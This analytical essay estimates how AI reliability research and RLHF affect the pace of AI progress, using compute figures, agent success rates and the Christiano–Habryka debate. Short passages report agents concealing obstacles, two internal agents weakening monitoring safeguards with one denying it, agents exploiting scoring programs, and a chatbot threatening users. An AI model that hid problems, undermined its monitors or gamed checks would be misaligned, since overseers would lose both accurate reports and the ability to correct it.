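In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which means it can move chips between research, model development, customers and internal use. It also told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded supply. A more popular product can therefore take chips away from research.

Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent in the later period therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, also puts customers' share of the $8.9 billion compute bill for that half-year at less than a third. Before the filing, Epoch AI, a research group, used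 press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of about 60 to 40.

Suppose Anthropic has 100 chips, of which 27 serve paying customers. It makes its agent more reliable, and customers want 20 percent more of it. If Anthropic can't get more chips, serving customers now takes 32.4 chips, and the number left for everything else, including research, falls from 73 to 67.6, a loss of 7.4 percent. To avoid this, Anthropic would need another 5.4 chips.

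Extra sales would easily pay for those chips. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, against $16.3 billion in revenue. If Anthropic had sold 20 percent more at the same margin, it would have earned another $3.3 billion and spent about $0.5 billion serving the extra customers. The remaining $2.8 billion would have paid for a 43 percent increase in the $6.5 billion of compute that did not serve paying customers. Some of that money would have gone to other uses, such as salaries, and competition may push the margin down. Even so, customers can pay for much more compute than they use, so serving them slows research only while the company can't buy more chips with their money.

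Serving customers apparently did not crowd out Anthropic's research over the past year. Kahn reports that the company's cost of serving customers rose 135 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Combined with Parekh's figures for compute costs, this implies that spending on everything else grew roughly fivefold. But "everything else" includes free users and the company's own use of Claude, and Anthropic might have been able to spend even more on research if customers had wanted less.

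OpenAI's spending seems to have moved the other way. Gan cites estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. Research may still have received more compute, because the total was growing. If a company's compute doubles while the research share falls from 75 to 50 percent, research gets a third more than before.

### What more research compute buys

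The final step links research compute to the pace of progress. Gan assumes a research elasticity (ε) of 0.5 in the main calibration, so the pace rises with the square root of research compute. One reason to expect diminishing returns is that a sensible lab runs its most promising experiments first, so extra chips go to less promising ones. Another is that some experiments depend on the results of others. For example, a lab can't choose the final settings for a training run until its smaller tests have finished, however many chips it owns.

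Gan also tries elasticities from 0.3 to 1. At 1, doubling the compute would double the pace, which seems optimistic unless chips are researchers' only constraint. A low value would fit a lab that has plenty of chips but few good ideas or too few people to interpret the results.

The following example is illustrative, since no company has reported the numbers it needs. Suppose reliability adds 20 percent to an AI company's revenue, and research compute rises by half that proportion, or 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the pace becomes:

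*1.10^0.5 = 1.049*

Research therefore goes about 4.9 percent faster.

Based on Anthropic's accounts, a reasonable starting assumption is that when revenue rises by a small percentage, compute spending rises by about half that percentage. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue grew nearly fifteenfold and its compute costs grew fourfold. Broken into small steps, that is a rise of about 10 percent in compute spending for each 20 percent rise in revenue. This pattern comes from one company and doesn't show that the revenue caused the spending. Some of the causation surely ran the other way, because Anthropic could not have served so many customers without more chips. The figures also cover all compute, not just research.

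To convert a faster pace into time, we can return to Gan's 18-month scenario, in which total compute doubles every six months. With an elasticity of 0.5, the speed that compute allows then doubles every 12 months. If a lab's pace is *m* times as high throughout, the number of months it needs, *T*, follows from:

*2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / m*

When *m* is 1.049, *T* is about 17.5 months, so the lab saves around 16 days. This is less than the 25 days found by dividing 18 months by 1.049, because the faster lab reaches each stage earlier, when it has fewer chips. For other elasticities, the 12 in the formula becomes 6/ε.

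| Extra revenue | Change in research compute | Elasticity | Change in pace | Effect on an 18-month period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10% | 0.5 | +4.9% | 16 days shorter |
| 20% | +10% | 0.3 | +2.9% | 12 days shorter |
| 20% | +10% | 1 | +10% | 22 days shorter |
| 20% | +20% | 0.5 | +9.5% | 31 days shorter |
| 20% | +2% | 0.5 | +1.0% | 3 days shorter |
| 5% | +2.5% | 0.5 | +1.2% | 4 days shorter |
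| 20% | −7.4% | 0.5 | −3.8% | 13 days longer |

In the last row, the company can't get more chips, so serving customers takes some away from research. The row treats everything that doesn't serve paying customers as research, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows that a better product can slow research down instead of speeding it up. This is most likely soon after the product improves, when demand has already risen and the new data centres are still under construction. A year or two later, the same improvement may speed research up.

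In these examples, the saving depends more on how much money reaches research compute than on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 20 percent increase in research compute saves about nine times as much as a 2 percent increase. With 10 percent more compute, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 1 less than doubles the saving. Better evidence on how AI companies divide their extra revenue would therefore narrow the range more than a precise value for ε.

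Most of the table probably overstates how much reliability research speeds up the next models. Each row assumes that the extra revenue lasts for the whole period, but a rival may match the improvement within months. The rows also cover only one company. If half of its new customers came from a competitor with similar spending habits, about half of the gain would disappear for the field as a whole. On the other hand, the table leaves out investors who respond to higher sales by supplying several times as much money. If they raised research compute by 50 percent, an elasticity of 0.5 would make research about 22 percent faster, but a single improvement in reliability is unlikely to attract that much investment.

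## Does reliability let AI do more of the research on AI?

Reliability probably does let AI do more of the research on AI, which would speed up progress even if it brought in no customers. Once researchers trust an agent to write code, run experiments and watch a training run overnight, they can use it to build the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this on a large scale. How much faster this makes them is less clear, and no published study separates the effect of reliability from that of capability. But there is strong reason to think reliability matters, because a researcher who has to check everything an agent does can't save much time, however capable the agent is.

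### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
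|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These were real jobs that researchers had given to agents, not questions from a fixed test. OpenAI described its method in a September report, also called *Research acceleration*. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the November comparison. If it still left those tasks out, the rates may be too favourable, because errors are most likely to go unnoticed when nobody can tell whether the work succeeded.

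OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which jobs they delegate. If they learned which jobs suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. The rate would understate any improvement in the agents if researchers started giving them harder jobs.

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An average success rate for "AI research" is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can take over a particular job.

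Anthropic measures how much of its model-development work AI does, not how often AI succeeds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

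Neither company's figures show whether agents learned to do new tasks or became more dependable at old ones. To find out, a lab could give last spring's agent and the current one the same tasks several times each. Tasks that the older agent solved sometimes and the current one solves every time would show a gain in reliability, while tasks that only the current agent can solve would show a gain in capability.

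### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can carry out an experiment perfectly and still waste a lab's computing time if the experiment was not worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model described the experiments it wanted, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for every model tested, so that their own programming skill did not affect the result.

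The eight tasks included selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task:

*compute multiplier = compute the expert needs for a given score / compute the model needs for the same score*

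A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. If the multiplier applied to all of a lab's experiments and the research elasticity were 0.5, the lab would progress about 52 percent faster than if the experts chose the experiments. Applying the multiplier that widely is a large assumption, because a frontier lab runs many experiments at once on thousands of chips.

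The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. So the recent gains come mostly from wasting fewer experiments, which is closer to an improvement in reliability than in peak ability.

AI agents still misjudge results. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much a score varied by chance when the same run was repeated, and the experts later ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Suppose a lab tests 100 changes to its training method, of which 10 really help. If a single run detects 80 percent of the useful changes, and luck makes 10 percent of the useless ones look good, the agent will report 8 real improvements and 9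 false ones, so more than half of its list will be wrong. Repeating those 17 runs would use some more compute but leave about 6 real improvements and 1 false one.

Clear scores, which real research often lacks, may also have helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had known the scoring method. Every component of the experiments the models proposed already appeared in the existing literature. The same was true of the experts' final submissions, so this may partly reflect the tasks and the short time available.

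### How checking limits the speed-up

Suppose a task takes a researcher *H* minutes by hand. The researcher can give it to an agent instead, spend *r* minutes reviewing the result, and redo the task by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the review catches every failure, then:

*speed-up = H / (r + (1 − p) × H)*

Delegating saves time only if *p* is greater than *r*/*H*. For a three-hour task, an agent with OpenAI's October success rate of 46 percent saves time only if review takes less than 83 minutes. The table shows the speed-up for other combinations. A value below 1 means the researcher would be faster working alone.

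| Agent's success rate | 10-minute review | 30-minute review | 90-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 46% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 15.3 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Raising an agent's success rate from 46 to 99 percent makes the researcher nine times as fast when errors are easy to spot, but only twice as fast when errors take 90 minutes to find. Even a perfect agent could do no better in the second case.

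Getting an agent to flag its doubtful results can therefore speed up research as much as getting it to make fewer errors. Suppose the agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and needs a 90-minute review learns to flag 30 percent of its results as doubtful, including every failure. The researcher then reviews only the flagged results, which takes an average of 27 minutes per task, and the speed-up rises from 1.4 to 2.9 even though the agent is no more capable. Any errors it failed to flag, though, would go straight into the next experiment.

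Undetected errors do more damage in research than in most jobs because later work builds on earlier results. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a faulty data filter in a training run may show up only as a slightly worse model weeks later.

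Researchers can't check agents' work less if the agents conceal problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal agents had weakened the safeguards that monitor agents' behaviour, and that one of the agents then denied it.

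Labs also have to check for cheating, since a high score may come from breaking the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read the records of every run and checked its accusations by hand. They found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, and they attribute this partly to careful prompts and tasks designed to prevent it. A lab that wants the same assurance has to put similar effort into its own experiments, or at least into repairing the scoring programs that agents exploit.

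Human review is already scarce. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review about the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, according to oversight data reported by IT之家. Staff can't keep up by reading more, so the company has to rely on other AI systems to check the rest, and those systems need to be reliable too.

Academic scientists use AI more cautiously. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. If AI takes over the easy parts of research first, the remaining requests will be those that need the most checking.

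### Are whole labs moving faster?

A randomised trial is the most convincing way to measure a speed-up. In the best-known one, METR found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The formula above produces slowdowns of this size when success rates are low and reviews are long.

Since then, agents' time horizons have grown from about two hours to a reported working week. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR tried to repeat the trial but could not finish it because developers were unwilling to work without AI, as the control group required. He warns against trusting reports that the follow-up found an 18 percent gain, since METR considered the data too compromised. If the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to give it up, a trial without them will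 understate the gain.

METR has since studied an entire company, using interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

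The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

New training methods may also explain Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed a year later. If Anthropic had just adopted the same training methods, agents explain much less of its acceleration than METR believes.

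OpenAI's data also raise doubts. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that researchers' use of coding agents has grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Agents may be producing a lot of work that nobody needs, and researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about "AI slop". But the supply of chips may also limit the number of experiments, in which case agents could still help by making each one more useful. The same interviewees said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

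In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the agents. If progress were proportional to staff, the first answer would imply that agents make a team 67 percent faster. With a research elasticity of 0.5, the second answer would imply only a 20 percent speedup. Both estimates depend on people's impressions, which were wrong in the 2025 trial. In May, METR similarly found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people answer such questions poorly.

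Even very good agents will speed up research only so far while people still have to do some of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most that research effort could rise if AI did its share of the tasks with unlimited computing power:

*maximum increase = (1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1 / (1 − σ))*

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is 0, it can't make up for it at all, and automating half of the tasks at most doubles research effort. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of them multiplies research effort by at most about 5.9. Reliability research raises this limit if it lets a lab automate more tasks that agents could already do, but not dependably.

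Tadepalli also asks whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. It did in 49 percent of his simulations. For this to happen, AI must take over tasks and get more research out of each chip, both quickly enough, and the second condition was harder to meet in 80 percent of the simulations. Reliability also helps meet the second condition by reducing retries, but the savings are limited. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent cuts the compute per finished task by 37.5 percent, while going from 80 to 100 percent would save only a fifth of what remains. Greater reliability on the same tasks can therefore speed up research a lot, but it can't keep research accelerating by itself.

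### Do the same agents speed up safety research?

Agents that speed up capability research can also work on safety, which might offset some of the danger of faster progress. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) provides some experimental support. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

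These faults were already well understood, and the agents could measure whether a method worked. Much safety research has no such measure. It is hard to score a plan for detecting a kind of deception that nobody has yet seen, and a wrong answer may look convincing for years. By the review formula, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks makes a researcher 3.9 times as fast when checking takes 10 minutes, but only 1.4 times as fast when it takes 90. If capability work is mostly quick to check and safety work is mostly slow to check, the same agent will widen the gap between them.

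AI systems are also poor at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this test compares models with experts' preferences, while theirs uses the results of experiments. A model could therefore score lower on *TASTE* by correctly disagreeing with the experts, though nobody has shown that this explains the low scores.

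More effort on safety doesn't necessarily come from agents either. OpenAI's estimate of its researchers' work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The company attributed this to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. Management decided to put more people on safety, and a lab could also decide to reserve a share of its agents for it.

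Some safety work will hardly speed up. Agents can draft a bill quickly, but legislators still need time to debate it, and a regulator needs time to hire inspectors. The most important alignment research is also hard to delegate, because a lab has to trust the agent's motives as well as its competence. Reliability research that makes agents more honest about their errors would help with this, and would also make them more useful for building the next model.

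## Did training on human feedback speed up AI, or would it have come anyway?

Training on human feedback probably sped up AI by only days or weeks, because other developers would eventually have built the method or something similar. The case is unusually well documented. People who wanted to make AI safe did much of the early work, and OpenAI used the method to make a hugely popular product. One of the method's inventors later debated the consequences in public.

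### From safety project to product

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he thought the simplest plausible way to control an advanced AI was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they liked. He also expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the method's deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start to work on the deeper problems.

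The first project succeeded, but an attempt in mid-2017 to apply the method to language models looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team that finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and polished the results until they seemed ready for products. Another colleague, Ryan Lowe, came to lead their deployment.

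The method has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning or imitation learning.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that people prefer.
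3. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the developer adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible under this rule:

*probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores two points higher, it is 88 percent. Ranking is useful because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. A retailer's clerk might struggle to write a good reply to an angry customer but easily pick the better of two drafts.

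The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. If it slightly overrates apologies, the language model may learn to apologise at length and forget the refund. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

*reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability after step 1)*

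A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### What InstructGPT showed

In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI applied these steps to GPT-3, its best-known language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them requests, mostly from its own customers. It used about 13,000 requests for the imitation step, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

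Contractors then compared the models' answers to new requests. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's instructions included worked examples. Models trained only by imitation fell between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so imitation accounted for part of the gain and training on the rankings for the rest.

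The comparison means that people asking for ordinary things got more use from a small model that did what they asked than from a large one that often didn't, though it doesn't mean that the small model knew as much. RLHF also took little computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3's pretraining had taken. These figures don't include the contractors' pay.

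RLHF also made the tuned models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an "alignment tax". OpenAI recovered some of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still did worse on translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

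Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lowered some of the model's benchmark scores but made it far more attractive to customers. A researcher who looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that RLHF would not speed up AI development.

### The argument over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022. Eight weeks later, Christiano published his defence of the earlier research. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious faults with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought it would also become more certain that somebody would have built it anyway.

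Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He valued that success at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

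Habryka reached a figure of that size by estimating how much AI investment depends on luck with products. He guessed that total investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, broadly defined to include spending inside large technology companies. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of that variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion for ChatGPT would be 8 to 20 percent of that. Every number here is a guess, but the arithmetic makes the claim less extravagant than it first sounded.

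Christiano accepted it on that definition, since it meant an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. The two then turned to how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks sooner | 8 to 16 weeks sooner |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Modest | At least half |
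| Would others have built RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Doubtful on a similar schedule |

Habryka's figure was higher because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and he guessed this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. Combining his two estimates gives a speed-up of at least four to eight weeks from RLHF alone. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI, on RLHF and early language models, had sped things up by "a few days".

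The research elasticity gives a rough check on these numbers. If investment rises by 2 to 5 percent for one year, all of the increase buys research compute, and the elasticity is 0.5, research goes 1 to 2.5 percent faster. That saves four to nine days, close to Christiano's estimate of under a week for a single year's increase. To reach Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, the extra investment has to be several times as effective as average or continue for years.

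### Was it the human feedback or the free chat window?

The best comparison available in early 2023 was between two models that OpenAI sold to programmers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model (RLHF). It released text-davinci-003 days before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF, text-davinci-003 should have been much better than text-davinci-002.

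Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A programmer who used the models most days agreed, and found that the big jump had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. On this view, ChatGPT took off because anyone could use it for free in a convenient chat window, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. But another commenter, who had run small Turing tests on 002, found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better from the day of its release.

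The comparison has two flaws. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so reinforcement learning may not have been the only difference between them. OpenAI had also trained 002 partly on its models' answers that people rated highest, so 002 had learned from human judgements too. The test therefore compares two ways of using human feedback. It supports Christiano if "RLHF" means reinforcement learning against a reward model, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had collected ratings.

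Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. A company with a reputation to protect worries about the worst things its chatbot might say, and two models with similar average scores can differ greatly when users try to provoke them. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot that called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened users. Habryka thought it proved this point, because he believed Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF and the result was not a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that well-made imitation models did not. Neither explanation could be confirmed from a single chatbot with no public record of its training.

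### How the two sides look now

Later events support Christiano's view that imitation could produce a good chatbot. In 2023, researchers at Meta tuned a model called LIMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no rankings and no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of comparisons. Yet Meta used RLHF and over a million human comparisons for its own chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, released two months later. Meta had good evidence that imitation could work and still paid for the alternative, which supports Habryka, at least on commercial value.

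He was also right that chatbots would attract a lot of money. Anthropic's financing in the first half of 2026 was eleven times the amount he attributed to ChatGPT. But we can't tell from this how much of the boom ChatGPT caused, because the underlying models would have improved without it.

Some of his evidence was weaker than it looked. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after Reuters reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. That figure came from Similarweb, an analytics firm that estimates traffic from outside. Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, passes on what he considers a much more reliable number from people with inside knowledge: over 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Growth was still extraordinarily fast, but the Reuters figure was a poor reason for so large an increase in his estimate.

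Willison also notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, and that its success came as a surprise. If OpenAI was right about its rivals, one of them would soon have released a similar chatbot. Anthropic already had one, which it used for research and did not release. Habryka didn't count Anthropic as an independent inventor, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The same objection applies to DeepMind, because Irving was one of the researchers behind the chatbot trained on human feedback that it described in September 2022. No lab is known to have developed RLHF for language models independently of the original group before ChatGPT appeared. Rivals adopted it within months of ChatGPT's release, which shows that it was easy to copy but not that they would have invented it soon.

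Habryka's strongest argument was that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a capabilities lab building its own version. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his case. Christiano replied that the models had improved a lot in the meantime, and that nobody had needed RLHF commercially until the models were good enough to sell as chatbots.

Even if a rival would have taken a while, ChatGPT's effect on investment could have been brief. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have done the same, ChatGPT added only three and a half months of that extra investment, or about $2.9 billion. If RLHF deserves half the credit, it added about $1.5 billion. But GPT-4 also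 used RLHF, so this calculation assumes OpenAI could have made GPT-4 attractive without it.

RLHF gave labs practice in running reinforcement learning on large language models, which may have been its largest technical effect, but neither man's estimate included it. Labs later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The practice probably helped, but it wasn't essential, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any human feedback.

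Christiano was probably right that RLHF had substitutes and would have come anyway, and wrong to treat it as a minor commercial matter. The evidence suggests that the speed-up was probably between one and eight weeks, more likely in the lower half of that range.

### Does it matter who gets there first?

One commenter objected that, on Christiano's defence, his work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science. A researcher who develops a method a year early brings forward its side effects as well as its benefits. So anyone who says the safety benefit of RLHF was large because it came early has to accept that the commercial effect came early too.

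*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the assumption that others are usually close behind. Before ChatGPT, few people worked at the forefront of machine learning and the market put little pressure on them, so good ideas could go unused. For example, users of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew that a language model does better when it reasons step by step, but the idea took a few years to spread. Labs then trained models to do it deliberately. This is a useful warning for ideas from before 2023, but with far more money and competition now, unused ideas of that value should be rarer.

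The same essay argues that a small head start compounds. If progress is exponential, an early push leads to a much larger difference later. A critic replied that this confuses capability with time, and the mathematics supports the critic. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months and a discovery raises it by 1 percent overnight. The field would have needed this long to make the same gain:

*12 months × log₂(1.01) = 0.17 months, or about 5 days*

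From then on, although the gap in capability grows, AI reaches every level of capability five days early, whether that level is one year away or ten. This holds in any model where the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, even if growth is faster than exponential.

Investment can break the rule, because a discovery's head start grows if it persuades investors to raise their spending faster from then on. The essay's defender gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20 percent a year to $12.4 billion after ten years. If all other AI investment also grows at 20 percent, the discovery's share of the total stays the same, and there is no extra compounding. The head start shrinks if progress has to wait for chips that arrive on a fixed schedule.

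A further objection is that small effects add up if every safety researcher dismisses them. To assess this, we need an estimate of the whole field's combined effect.

### The estimate of under 1 percent

In another online discussion, Christiano estimated that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He reasoned that adding 10 percent more capability researchers would speed up progress by perhaps 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on compute. He expected safety researchers to have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

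His figures of 10 and 3 percent imply a simple rule:

*pace = (1 + 0.1 × B)^0.31*

*B* is how much a safety researcher accidentally contributes to capabilities, as a share of what a researcher working directly on them contributes. A similar calculation from the same debate puts *B* at about 10 percent. Its author had the impression that many people in AI safety would say 100 percent, or even 1,000 percent for good alignment work.

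| Value of *B* | Speed-up of the whole field | Time saved over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 11 days |
| 33% | 1% | 37 days |
| 100% | 3% | 106 days |
| 1,000% | 24% | 1.9 years |

The estimate of under 1 percent therefore holds only if a safety researcher contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does. This assumption seems safe for many topics. Someone who studies how to detect deception or writes tests for dangerous knowledge probably contributes almost nothing. But someone who repairs the graders used in reinforcement learning could easily contribute more than a third as much.

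The estimate also treats influence as evenly spread, but in any field a few ideas have most of the influence. Suppose safety research in general has a *B* of 10 percent and saves 11 days over ten years. If one idea in that decade brings progress forward by another four weeks, the middle of the range for RLHF, the total becomes 39 days, or 1.1 percent. That idea would speed up progress more than the rest of the field's work combined and push the total over the 1 percent limit.

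RLHF is the clearest candidate for such an idea, but it may be the only one of its size. People have also proposed interpretability, but its documented contribution to model design is small. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, came from language researchers at Google. Generative pretraining, the source of GPT-3's knowledge, came from Alec Radford at OpenAI. Christiano points out that neither had anything to do with alignment. Focusing on RLHF also introduces some selection bias, because we remember it for its success and forget the many safety methods that were never used outside the laboratory.

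*What just happened?*, a retrospective on the past decade, argues instead that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing frontier capabilities and helped the three leading AI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Christiano agreed that people who cared about safety had sped up AI, above all by training GPT-3, but he saw this as deliberate capability work. The 1 percent estimate is surely far too low if it covers everything that safety-minded people did, including founding companies and building larger models. If it covers only the accidental effects of safety research, it is a reasonable guess for a typical year but too low for a year that produces another advance like RLHF.

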